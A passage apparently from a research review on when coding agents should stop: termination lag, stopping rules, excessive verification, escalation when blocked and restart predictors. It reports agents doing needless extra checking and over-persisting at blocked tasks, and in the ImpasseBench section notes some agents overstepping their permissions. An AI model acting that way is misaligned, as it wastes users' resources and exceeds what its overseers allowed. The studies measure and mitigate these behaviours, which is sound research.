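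In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) placed a logging program between the agent and its model. The program saved the current patch after every step. After the run, they applied the benchmark's hidden tests to each distinct patch. The agent never received the results, so the testing could not influence its decisions.

Let *S* be the number of steps in a run, and let *F* be the first step after which the patch passes the hidden tests. The *termination lag* is

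*TL* = *S* − *F*,

and the normalised lag is the share of the run that comes after the first correct patch:

*NTL* = (*S* − *F*) / *S*.

Suppose an agent correctly fixes the parser's crash on empty input at step 10, then reruns tests, inspects the functions that call the parser and rereads its changes before submitting at step 50. Here *S* = 50 and *F* = 10, so the lag is 40 steps and the normalised lag is 80%. If the agent had submitted the same fix at step 11, the lag would have been one step, or 9%.

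Cim and colleagues tested five models in the OpenHands harness on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual (300 tasks in nine programming languages) and SWE-bench Pro. The table's two lag columns show medians for solved runs, and the other two columns show shares of the runs that reached a correct patch at some point.

| Model and benchmark | First code edit already correct | Lag in steps | Normalised lag | Correct patch lost for good |
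|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 82% | 16 | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 66% | 18 | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 70% | 57 | 60% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48% | 56 | 54% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 80% | 6 | 36% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verified | Not given | 10 | 54% | Not given |
| Seed-OSS, Pro | 38% | Not given | Not given | 4% |

The first four rows are the core settings, where the median lag was 35% to 60% of the run. A high percentage can still mean few steps, since Claude Haiku 5.5 typically worked for only ten steps after its patch was correct, yet that was more than half of its run. The lag also appeared in a second harness, mini-SWE-agent, where Qwen3-Coder had a median lag of 12 steps, or 37% of the run.

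On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder typically made its first code edit at step 30. Before that, it mostly worked on finding and understanding the fault. In 82% of the runs that reached a correct patch, this first edit was already correct.

### What agents do with the extra steps

After the first correct patch, agents spent 48% to 63% of their remaining steps on verification, such as running tests, writing new ones or building the project. They spent another 15% to 29% on exploration, such as reading files and reviewing changes. Only 2% to 6% of the steps were further edits to the program, except for Seed-OSS on the harder SWE-bench Pro tasks, where edits reached 19%.

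Late steps are also expensive, because the model receives the accumulated context at every step. In the core settings, the context typically grew by 28% to 78% between the first correct patch and the end of the run. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 600 recorded runs and found that the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, compared with 4% for the average length of tool outputs. It did not test whether agents could skip turns and still solve as many tasks.

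Extra work can also break a correct patch. Of the runs that reached a correct patch, 61% to 96% kept it correct to the end, and others broke it and then repaired it. On the multilingual tasks, Laguna-XS.2 broke and repaired the patch in 31% of the runs that reached one. Runs with such a repair have a long lag partly because the agent had to fix what it broke.

In between 1% and 8% of the runs, the agent broke a correct patch and never fixed it. Laguna-XS.2 solved 48% of the multilingual tasks, and these figures imply that it would have solved about 52% if it had always stopped at its first correct patch.

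*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem by examining 914 failed SWE-agent runs in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 97 of them, the agent overwrote or corrupted an earlier edit that had closely resembled part of the human fix. In five, the earlier patch was identical to the human fix, and all five patches passed the hidden tests when the researchers restored them. Saving checkpoints can therefore rescue a run, but the agent would have to know which one to restore.

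An agent can lose a working fix while cleaning up. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes four runs in which a MiniMax model corrected a grammar for physical units and regenerated the parser files from it. The agent's checks passed, and it then had to decide whether to keep the generated files or remove them as clutter. In the unsuccessful runs, it removed them and lost the fix.

### Rules that count passing tests

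An agent cannot stop at step *F*, because it does not know when the hidden tests would pass. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) therefore tested stopping rules that use only what the agent can observe. They studied about 6,000 runs in which eight open models attempted SWE-bench Verified tasks using mini-SWE-agent or SWE-agent.

They call their method *anytime evaluation*. For each recorded run, they recover the patch after every command, usually by replaying the commands without the model. They then score each distinct patch with the hidden tests and add up the cost so far. A rule that only ends the run cannot change anything before that point, so they can work out which patch it would have submitted and how much it would have saved. This assumes that the replay reproduces the original states. The final patch matched in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, but intermediate states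 could still have differed.

Comparing two endings of the same run also removes much of the random variation. The researchers estimate that detecting a change of two percentage points in the share of tasks solved would require 56 tasks with this method and about 1,200 with separate runs, which is more than twice as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

The rules rely on self-tests, which in this study means commands that run the repository's own test tools after the agent has changed something. *First pass* submits the patch at the first passing self-test. *Twice passed* waits until two successive passing self-tests have run on the same patch. This invented run shows the difference:

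| Step | What the agent does | What a rule would do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Makes the parser accept an empty string | Nothing |
| 14 | Runs the parser tests, which pass | First pass submits this patch |
| 17 | Makes the parser accept an empty file too | Nothing |
| 19 | Runs the tests, which pass | Nothing, because the patch has changed since step 14 |
| 24 | Runs the same tests again, which pass | Twice passed submits the new patch |
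| 40 | Finishes cleaning up and submits | The run would have ended here without a rule |

Here, first pass would miss the repair for empty files. Twice passed would keep that repair and skip the last 16 steps.

Both rules leave a lot of work that could be cut for the main model, Qwen3.6-27B. In mini-SWE-agent, a self-test passed in 60% of its runs, and the model then ran 18 more commands on average. Those commands made up 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80% to 87% of those runs, the model submitted the patch it already had when the self-test passed. In SWE-agent, 66% of the cost came after the first passing self-test.

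### How much could stopping save?

Yang and colleagues calculated, in hindsight, two upper bounds on how much stopping earlier could save without reducing the number of tasks solved. Both rely on the hidden tests, which no real agent can see when deciding whether to stop.

Under the narrower bound, a run can end only at a passing self-test or at its original end. It ends at the earliest of these points where the patch is correct, or at the cheapest point if the patch is never correct at any of them. This would save 25% of the cost for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent and 57% in SWE-agent. It would save at most 5% for models whose runs rarely showed the repository's tests passing.

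Under the wider bound, a run can end after any command, which would save 73% to 90%. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, the saving would be 75%, with 39 points from stopping successful runs as soon as the patch is correct and 36 points from abandoning runs that never succeed. Abandoning those runs requires predicting that they will fail.

The twice-passed rule achieved much of the narrower saving. The researchers designed it on one set of runs and then tested it on 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent. They had written down their criteria in advance, though in dated internal records rather than a public registry. The criteria required the 95% confidence interval to rule out a cost saving below 10% and a loss of more than two points in tasks solved.

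With the rule, cost was 22.8% lower and the solve rate was 1.0 percentage point lower. The rule met the cost criterion but not the quality criterion. The interval did not exclude a loss of more than two points, so the experiment did not establish *non-inferiority*. The new runs also used tasks from earlier tests of the rule, so they are weak evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar projects.

An earlier analysis of the same runs found no loss and passed the test, but it ignored changes that the agent had staged in Git. Some finished patches therefore looked empty and counted as failures, which made running to the end seem worse than it was. Correcting this error reversed the conclusion about quality.

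First pass saved more, 24% to 31% across the sets of runs in mini-SWE-agent, but solved up to 3.9 points fewer tasks.

A rule based on the repository's tests also works only if the agent runs them. Qwen3-Coder issued only 34 recognisable test commands in 230 runs, and the twice-passed rule never applied. It usually checked its work with scripts it wrote. In *Termination Lag*, the same model spent most of its extra steps on verification, so an agent can have a long lag that this rule cannot shorten. Counting successful scripts as passing tests is risky because doing so lowered Qwen3.6-27B's solve rate by 5.7 to 8.7 points.

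### When stopping early costs solved tasks

Stopping early affects the score only if the agent would later have changed whether the patch passes the hidden tests. For each run, Yang and colleagues define the effect of stopping as *Q*ₛₜₒₚ − *Q*ₑₙ𝒹. *Q*ₛₜₒₚ is 1 if the patch passes the hidden tests when the rule stops the run and 0 if it fails. *Q*ₑₙ𝒹 is the same measure for the patch at the run's original end.

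This difference is zero when the rule never stops the run, and also when the patch stays the same after the stopping point. Only the remaining runs can affect the average, so

Δ*Q* = −*r* × *u* × *δ*.

- *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops.
- *u* is the share of those runs in which the final patch would have been different.
- *δ* is the average of *Q*ₑₙ𝒹 − *Q*ₛₜₒₚ in the runs with a different final patch. It equals the share of these that later work repairs minus the share that it breaks.

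These are the values for the twice-passed rule with Qwen3.6-27B:

| Quantity | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| *r*, runs stopped | 0.88 | about 0.43 |
| *u*, patch would have changed | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| *δ*, net repairs per changed patch | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Δ*Q*, change in tasks solved | −2.8 points | −0.3 points |

Out of 1,000 SWE-agent runs, the rule would stop 880, and 352 of those would have ended with a different patch. The later changes would have repaired about 28 more patches than they broke (0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.028), so stopping early would lose those repairs. Out of 1,000 mini-SWE-agent runs, the rule would stop about 430, only 43 patches would have changed, and the net loss would be three. The share of mini-SWE-agent runs stopped, 0.43, is approximate because it is calculated from the other three figures, which are rounded.

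The harnesses differ mainly in how often the agent changes its patch after passing the tests twice. SWE-agent prompts for a review before submission, and its runs were nearly twice as long. Its extra work sometimes helped. Between the first passing self-test and the end of the run, 24 failing patches became correct and three correct ones broke.

The contrast is probably smaller than it looks in the table. The −0.3 for mini-SWE-agent includes the runs the researchers used to design the rule, and on those runs the rule happened to raise the score. Across the other 772 runs, the reported results average to a loss of about 1.3 points.

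Later work can also do more harm than good. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *δ* was −0.18, and the twice-passed rule cut the cost by 13.5% and raised the share of tasks solved by 0.9 points. A team could measure *r* and *u* from its own agent's logs, but would need trusted hidden tests to tell whether *δ* is positive or negative.

### Telling, asking and training an agent to stop

Yang and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, which was to replace the prompt's advice to test edge cases with an instruction to submit once the fix worked and the relevant tests passed. Cost fell by 8.4%, short of their 10% target, and runs were about one step shorter. Most of the extra checking therefore did not come from the advice to test edge cases.

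When asked at its first passing self-test whether it would submit now, the agent said yes in 6% to 7% of 439 cases. It often ignored the question and issued another test command. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued, the patch was already correct.

A separate copy of the model did somewhat better as a judge. It received the issue, the patch and the test output, but not the history of the run. Stopping at its approval saved 14.0%, while the twice-passed rule saved 20.8% on the same runs. The judge was too cautious, judging that 160 of 272 correct patches needed more work.

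The researchers then trained the agent to follow the rule, which they call *stop distillation*. They took the agent's own runs, cut each one where the rule would have stopped it, and added a submission as the correct next action. They also included earlier points in the runs, where the correct next action was whatever the agent had done. The training minimised

−Σ [log *p*(submit | *h*ₛₜₒₚ) + Σₖ log *p*(*a*ₖ₊₁ | *h*ₖ)],

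where the outer sum runs over the training runs, *h*ₖ is the history up to command *k*, and *a*ₖ₊₁ is the agent's next action. The first term teaches the model when to submit, and the second keeps its other behaviour from drifting.

The trained agent needed no external rule. The researchers trained it with six random seeds and tested each version on 256 tasks. On average, cost fell by 30.0% and the share of tasks solved fell by 1.2 percentage points. The saving was reliable, but the change in the share solved ranged from −3.1 to +1.2 points across seeds, so the loss could again exceed two points.

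The position of the submissions in the training data was essential. Training on the same runs without added submissions saved nothing. When the researchers put submissions at random earlier points, the agent learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of tasks. In SWE-agent, training saved 56.9% but lowered the agent's solve rate by 3.2 percentage points, so the agent had also learned the rule's weakness there.

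*EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses past experience instead of test counts to guide early stopping. It cut cost by 31.8% on average across several agents, and the share of tasks solved fell by at most 0.2%. EET ended only 11.3% of the runs early, so part of the saving may come from the guidance it gave in other runs. Yang and colleagues did not compare their rules with EET, so it is unclear which works better for the same agent.

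### Why rewarding success does not teach stopping

*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the extra checking. Once a patch is correct, submitting it and running another test usually lead to the same final score, though the extra test adds to the cost of the run. The paper calls such a point a *silent fork*.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only success has no reason to prefer either action. Let π(*a* | *s*) be the model's probability of choosing action *a* in situation *s*, and let *Q* be the expected reward, which is the same for every action at a silent fork. The contribution of this choice to training is then

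Σₐ ∇π(*a* | *s*) × *Q* = *Q* × ∇Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) = *Q* × ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Penalising unnecessary checks should help in principle, but a penalty on the whole run gives the model too little information. If a run contains six silent forks and the model has a 0.7 probability of choosing well at each, it chooses well at all six in only 12% of runs. Luo and colleagues tried such a penalty with a training method that compares groups of runs on the same task. When the prompt did not specify how much to check, all the runs received the same reward in 71% of groups, so the model could learn nothing from those groups. Unnecessary checking had not decreased after 12 rounds.

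The researchers had more success when they focused on the point where each run made its first unnecessary check. They had the model generate alternatives from that point and trained it to prefer an acceptable one. On unfamiliar projects, the share of runs with unnecessary checks fell from 70.3% to 58.9%, and the median run time fell from 143 to 90 seconds. The model had only 4 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in larger ones.

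Training only against excess work led the model to submit without a required check in 11.9% of runs on one set of tasks. Adding examples where the model should check before submitting removed this problem. An agent trained simply to use fewer steps could also learn to skip checks.

Stronger models also check too much, but mostly when they aren't told how much to check. The researchers compared prompts that specified the amount of checking with prompts that did not, using 48 test tasks. The table gives the share of runs with excessive checking.

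| Model | Amount stated | Amount left open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.6% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.7% | 78.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.4% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.4% | 97.9% |

Runs with excessive checks succeeded about as often as the others. Among successful runs of the same task by the same model, those with excessive checks took 1.46 times as long at the median.

These rates depend on a strict definition of excess. Running the project's full test suite counted as excessive if the task did not call for it, and this accounted for about 50 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 64 percentage points. Many maintainers would consider a full test run a sensible precaution. The researchers also used artificial tasks so that they could decide objectively how much checking each one needed.

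*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where extra precautions are easier to identify as unnecessary. It draws on 18,922 sessions with real developers and uses pairs of tasks that differ only in one piece of evidence, such as whether a person or an automated system will check the work later. Strong models took a precaution in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs even when the evidence made it unnecessary.

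### Waste or reasonable checking?

The extra steps are arguably reasonable, because a patch that passes the agent's own tests is often still wrong. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the patch failed the hidden tests about 30% of the time when a self-test had passed. Even when the agent had run the file or module that contained the hidden tests, 28% of the patches were wrong, because its version of the tests lacked the maintainers' additions.

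Hidden tests also don't cover everything that matters to a maintainer. An agent may spend some of the lag writing a regression test, removing temporary files or looking for side effects. Extra review can prevent later defects, as it did for Claude Opus 5 in Patel and colleagues' experiment. A patch can therefore pass the hidden tests before it is ready to submit, so the lag is an upper limit on wasted effort.

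An agent's doubt about its patch is useful only if further work finds the problem. In mini-SWE-agent, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a self-test had a wrong patch at the time, yet only 2% to 6% went from a wrong patch to a correct one, compared with 7% to 9% in SWE-agent. The later checks in mini-SWE-agent were probably based on the same misunderstanding as the patch.

Whether that is worth the money depends on the value of a solved task. Let *C*ⱼ be the average cost, and *Q*ⱼ the share of tasks solved, when every run stops at the *j*-th pass on one patch. Waiting for another pass is worthwhile if a solved task is worth more than

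(*C*ⱼ₊₁ − *C*ⱼ) / (*Q*ⱼ₊₁ − *Q*ⱼ).

In SWE-agent, waiting for a second, third or fourth pass used 0.8 to 8.4 million new input tokens per additional solved task. For mini-SWE-agent, further passes made almost no difference on one set of 178 tasks, so it was best to stop at the first.

Some of the checking seems unnecessary. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,200 runs in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent and found that agents repeated identical tests on an unchanged patch in 50% to 83% of tasks. Some agents did not know how to run the project's tests or had cut off the output, while others kept reconsidering the same diagnosis. The repeated tests accounted for at most 5.4% of the cost. Together with rereading code and rewriting nearly identical scripts, they accounted for 7% to 23%.

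Hu and colleagues then wrote seven general principles, such as rerunning a test only when the code has changed or there is new evidence. Adding them to the prompt clearly reduced cost by 8% to 42% in six of eight settings, and usually made no clear difference to the share of tasks solved. This saved more than Yang and colleagues did by telling the agent to submit early, perhaps because the principles also reduced wasted reading and script writing before the patch was ready.

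Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found redundant steps in 50.7% of passing runs and 47.6% of failing ones, so their presence does not indicate that a run is going badly.

The wording of a prompt can make an agent do more unnecessary work after its patch is correct. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) compared different wordings on 24 tasks. Asking for unusually strong certainty led agents to run more checks after they had already succeeded, but did not improve their success rate. In one extreme run, the agent repeated a passing test suite six times. However, on a task with an ambiguous specification, three of five runs failed when the prompt encouraged stopping early, because the agent had not read a requirements file in the repository. All five runs with the ordinary prompt succeeded.

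The tests that agents write for themselves may help them solve only a few more tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Other differences between the models could explain this, so the researchers also told Kimi and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to create test files. Kimi then used 49.0% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer of the 500 tasks. DeepSeek used 32.9% fewer input tokens and solved nine fewer tasks.

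Neither loss was statistically significant, but the uncertainty ranges allow for a drop of about six percentage points. The test files contained many more statements that print a value than statements that check one. Agents seem to use these files partly to learn how the program behaves, so some steps that look like verification may be exploration.

This evidence suggests that some checking after a test passes is reasonable, but that much of the work agents do after that point is excessive. Agents would do better to run a different check than to repeat one that has already passed. How long they should continue depends on the harness, the model and what happens to the patch next. A small loss in quality from stopping sooner may be acceptable if a developer will review every patch, but not if the changes are used without review.

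### Why the rule does not carry over to other tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from repairs and similar issues. No one has tested an equivalent of the twice-passed rule for refactoring or explanation tasks, and applying the rule to them unchanged would often give the wrong result.

In a refactoring, the project's tests should pass before the agent begins and after every sound edit. If the agent renamed one of ten functions and ran the tests twice, it would submit the patch under the rule with nine functions left to rename. The rule would never apply to an explanation, or to a stale bug report when the agent correctly leaves the code alone, because neither produces a patch. If the task is to write a regression test that is meant to fail, two passes would be a reason to keep working.

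## When should an agent stop without finishing?

An agent sometimes has to stop before it has a correct patch. Its environment may make the task impossible without outside help, its current attempt may be going badly, or its budget may run out. How it should stop depends on the reason. If the agent doesn't have permission to change the project's files, a new attempt would fail for the same reason, so it should ask a person for access. If it has misdiagnosed the fault, starting again may be enough.

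### Blocked tasks

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise a task they cannot complete alone. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, starts from 102 solvable repair tasks in ten Python projects and adds twelve kinds of blocker, in four categories. The sandbox in the table is the isolated environment where the agent's commands run.

| Category | Blockers | What the agent should do |
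|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | Read-only file system, full disk, unreadable source files, write-protected source files, missing dependency, sandbox lost early | Try reasonable remedies, then report what outside help it needs |
| Verification limit | Unreadable tests, damaged Python installation, sandbox lost after an edit | Save useful edits and report what it could not test |
| Temporary fault | Git command that fails once, sandbox that fails twice | Try again and carry on |
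| Task mismatch | Reported bug already absent | Check the behaviour, report the mismatch and change nothing |

Eight models attempted the tasks in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. To succeed across the tasks, an agent has to keep trying after temporary faults but give up when a barrier is persistent.

Agents run into a blocker at different times, so no fixed step number can mark the right moment to stop. For each blocker, Chen and colleagues wrote a card that the agents never see, listing the evidence an agent needs before it can reasonably conclude that it is stuck. A program compares the run with the card. The *step of sufficient evidence* is the first step by which the agent has seen everything the card requires:

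- For write-protected source files, the agent needs a refused edit, plus either a listing that shows who owns the files or a refused attempt to change the permissions.
- For a missing dependency, it needs an import error that names the module, plus a failed attempt to install or download it.
- For a lost sandbox, it needs three failed calls in a row, because the temporary fault causes the same error twice before it clears.

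Stopping at a persistent barrier before this step is a *premature handoff*, and continuing to work after it is *over-persistence*. Suppose the agent is fixing a parser that crashes on empty input, but the parser's source folder is write-protected. The system blocks the agent's edit at step 4 and its attempt to change the permissions at step 5. Handing over at step 4 would be premature, because changing the permissions might have worked. Further attempts from step 6 on are over-persistence.

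These rules are conventions for when an agent has good reason to stop. Recovery may still be possible at that point, since a lost sandbox could come back after a fourth failed call.

When barriers persisted, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, on average by about step 7.5. Yet in 33.5% of runs they used all 80 steps, despite already having enough evidence in every case. Chen and colleagues call this the *evidence-action gap*. In some runs, agents also overstepped their permissions after gathering the evidence.

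The agents could have stopped earlier, because the tool for finishing a task let them report their work as unverified. Coding skill did not determine which models persisted. Qwen3-Coder 30B solved the fewest unblocked tasks (43.1%) and almost never reached the step limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 67.6% of them but reached the limit in 40.5% of runs with a persistent barrier.

The models also persisted in different ways. After losing the sandbox early, Kimi K2.5 made later calls that were identical to earlier ones 79.3% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 persisted about as long, but only 5.9% of its later calls were repeats. A rule that detects repeated commands would therefore catch Kimi K2.5 but miss Claude Haiku 4.5.

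### Giving agents a way to hand over

In a second version of the harness, Chen and colleagues added a tool for *escalation*, which ends a run by handing the task to a person with a report of what blocks it. They told the agents to use it for lasting problems with the environment. They compared 4,271 pairs of runs, one with the tool and one without, in which the agent gathered sufficient evidence both times.

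The tool cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of tool calls made after the agent had sufficient evidence from 38.9 to 17.5. Agents had sufficient evidence at about the same step with or without the tool, so the tool changed what they did afterwards. In FixedBench, giving agents permission to leave the code alone had a similar effect. In both experiments, the new option came with instructions, so it is unclear how much the option alone would have helped.

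The table covers the persistent barriers. Its last column gives the share of handoff reports that a judge model rated as sufficient for a person to act on.

| Model | Reached a limit without the tool | Reached a limit with the tool | Runs with a handoff report | Reports judged sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% | 59.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% | 52.7% |
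| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% | 92.1% |

The two GPT models never reached the limit, but the tool still made them stop sooner. Once it had sufficient evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra made 10.4 more calls without the tool and 1.6 with it. The smaller Qwen model mostly ignored the tool and kept reporting its work as complete but unverified.

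The tool's benefit also depended on the blocker. When source files were write-protected, the share of runs with an acceptable ending rose from 17.9% without the tool to 72.9% with it. When the reported bug was already absent, the tool brought no clear gain. Only about 11% of runs ended acceptably with or without it, even though agents could escalate or simply report that the bug was absent.

Making it easier to hand over led to a few premature handoffs. When the sandbox failed twice and then recovered, agents escalated with an empty patch in ten of the 816 runs with the escalation tool, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi K2.5. In all ten, the agent encountered the error while using the file editor. In 14 other runs that began with the same editor error, these two models kept working, and they produced a correct patch in eight.

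For Qwen3-Coder 30B, the researchers added a rule-based monitor to the harness. It checks tool results for patterns, such as a refused edit, restricted ownership and a refused permission change on the same file. When a pattern appears, the harness reminds the agent to consider what work it can still do and offers a partly filled-in handoff report. The agent still decides what to do.

Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on 102 SWE-bench Verified tasks they had not used to design it. If the agent escalated, a script removed the blocker and the agent continued with its remaining steps. With the monitor, the share of blocked runs in which the agent escalated rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share in which it solved the task rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on unblocked tasks hardly changed.

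Over half of the additional solved tasks had the same blocker, write-protected source files. The number solved with that blocker rose from 2 to 43 out of 102. When the sandbox was lost early, the number solved fell from 32 to 26. The monitor gives no reminders about a lost sandbox, because connection errors alone do not show whether the loss is temporary. The gains therefore depend on how well the rules cover the blockers an agent meets.

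An escalation is useful only if the next person can take over the work. Almost all of the 3,149 reports identified the blocker and the help needed, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress. In the parser example, an agent might request write access without mentioning that it has found the faulty line and written a test it couldn't run. The developer, or the agent when it resumes, would then have to repeat that work. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the reports without being told which model wrote them, but its own reports scored highest, so it may have favoured its own style.

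### Why it is hard to spot a failing attempt

Many runs fail even without a blocker. Yang and colleagues estimated that abandoning them early would save money, but the harness would have to predict which runs will fail.

Published predictors of agent failure often look accurate because they recognise difficult tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tasks from Django. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that never looks at a run could still look accurate by giving every attempt at the easy task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the hard task a 90% risk.

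Researchers usually score predictors by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one. A tie counts as half, so guessing scores 0.5. The Django example has ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
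- In 18 pairs, both runs are attempts at the same task, so they tie and count as 9.
- In one pair, the failure comes from the easy task and the success from the hard one, so the predictor is wrong.

The AUC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, which looks excellent. Among attempts at the same task, however, it is exactly 0.5. In general,

AUC(all pairs) = *w* × AUC(same task) + (1 − *w*) × AUC(different tasks),

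where *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task, attempted by the same model. It is 18% in the example but below 0.1% in the large collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined. A high overall AUC therefore reveals almost nothing about whether a predictor can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

A difficulty score can help a team decide which tasks should get more of its budget. But if a new attempt at the same task would get the same score as the current one, the score is no reason to restart.

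### Continue or start again?

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, looked for early signs of failure in 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and harness. They examined each run after 20,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes). In the largest collection, 88% of the runs still active at that point had run a test, and 33% had edited code.

None of the predictors tested reliably predicted which attempts at the same task would succeed. The predictors were counts of the agent's actions, a method trained only on differences between attempts at the same task, and a small language model. At 20,000 tokens, all had a same-task AUC of about 0.50, which is chance level. In the largest collection, the AUC for action counts rose to 0.56 by 60,000 tokens, but only 23% of the runs were still active by then.

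The researchers then used the recorded runs to estimate the effect of restarting. At 20,000 tokens, their rule stopped the half of active runs with the lowest predicted chance of success and replaced each with another recorded attempt at the same task. The two attempts shared a budget of 75,000 tokens, so the replacement had to finish within 55,000. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with random restarts of the same number of runs for comparison.

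| Harness and model | Continue | Restart runs with low scores | Restart at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

The predictor beat random restarts in two rows even though it could not tell attempts apart. To explain this, Srinivasan and colleagues define the value of restarting a run as

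*v* = *G* − *C*,

where *G* is the chance that a replacement succeeds within the remaining budget, and *C* is 1 if the original run would have succeeded and 0 otherwise. The predictor mostly stopped runs on hard tasks, where *C* was usually 0 and there was little to lose. Almost all of its advantage came from this choice of tasks. Choosing between attempts at the same task changed the result by at most 0.24 percentage points.

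Continuing was better than either kind of restart in all four rows. It gave a better balance of cost and success in 216 of 224 combinations of budget, stopping threshold, harness and restart rule, and tied in seven others. A restarted agent repeats the early exploration and has fewer tokens left to finish, so a restart rule can beat random restarts and still not be worth using.

In a simulation by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, using a predictor to stop runs early increased the number of tasks solved only when the predictor's same-task AUC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The early predictors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

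### Restarts that keep some of the work

Restarting can help if the new attempt keeps the old edits and gets a full budget. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to monitor each run. When the model raised an alarm, a new run began without the old conversation but could inspect and apply the earlier edits. The edits were not applied at first, and the prompt described them as unverified.

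Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of tasks without intervention. It solved 71.8% when alarms stopped runs and restarted them with access to the old edits, even though the alarms were set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting without the old edits reached only 66.8%. False alarms did less harm when the edits were kept. Of the runs that would have succeeded but were stopped, 8.8% ended in failure with the edits, compared with 27.5% without them.

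The improvement took 43.8% more tokens, so it doesn't contradict the finding that continuing is better under a shared budget. Wang and colleagues also didn't test whether using the extra tokens differently would have solved more tasks. Still, the result suggests that starting from clean code helps, because the agent can then leave the old edits out. These agents started that way, whereas USEagent kept adjusting misplaced patches that were already part of its task.

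Good moments to restart do exist, but they are expensive to find. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restored intermediate states of 47 failed runs and let the agent continue from each one many times. This gave an estimate of *V*, the chance of success from that state with the remaining budget. Their rule restarts at the first step *t* where

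*R*(*B* − *t*) − *V*(*h*ₜ) ≥ 0.10.

Here *h*ₜ is the history up to step *t*, *B* is the total step budget, and *R* is the chance that a fresh run succeeds within the remaining steps.

Restarting at these points raised expected success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, assuming that the rule never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. In 240 real restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. But analysing one failed run took an average of 331 continuations, so doing this during ordinary work would not save money.

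Asking a language model to find the first mistake takes less computation but did not work. Restarting at the step it marked lowered expected success by 3 to 8 points, depending on the model. At about two thirds of the marked steps that Shen and colleagues tested, the agent's chance of success had not fallen. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in that chance came at or before the agent's first edit, often when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis during an ordinary search or read.

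### When the budget runs out

A limit on tokens or steps ends hopeless runs without anyone having to identify them, but it also ends some that would have succeeded. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on 136 small Python repair tasks. In each turn, the model submitted a complete program and received the number of hidden tests the program passed.

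Capping runs at about two attempts lowered the share that solved the task from 73.5% to 53.5%, but it also reduced the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. Without the cap, a quarter of the runs continued until they reached a safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and these runs used most of the total. The cap therefore saved many tokens on runs that were making no progress, but it also stopped others that needed more than two attempts.

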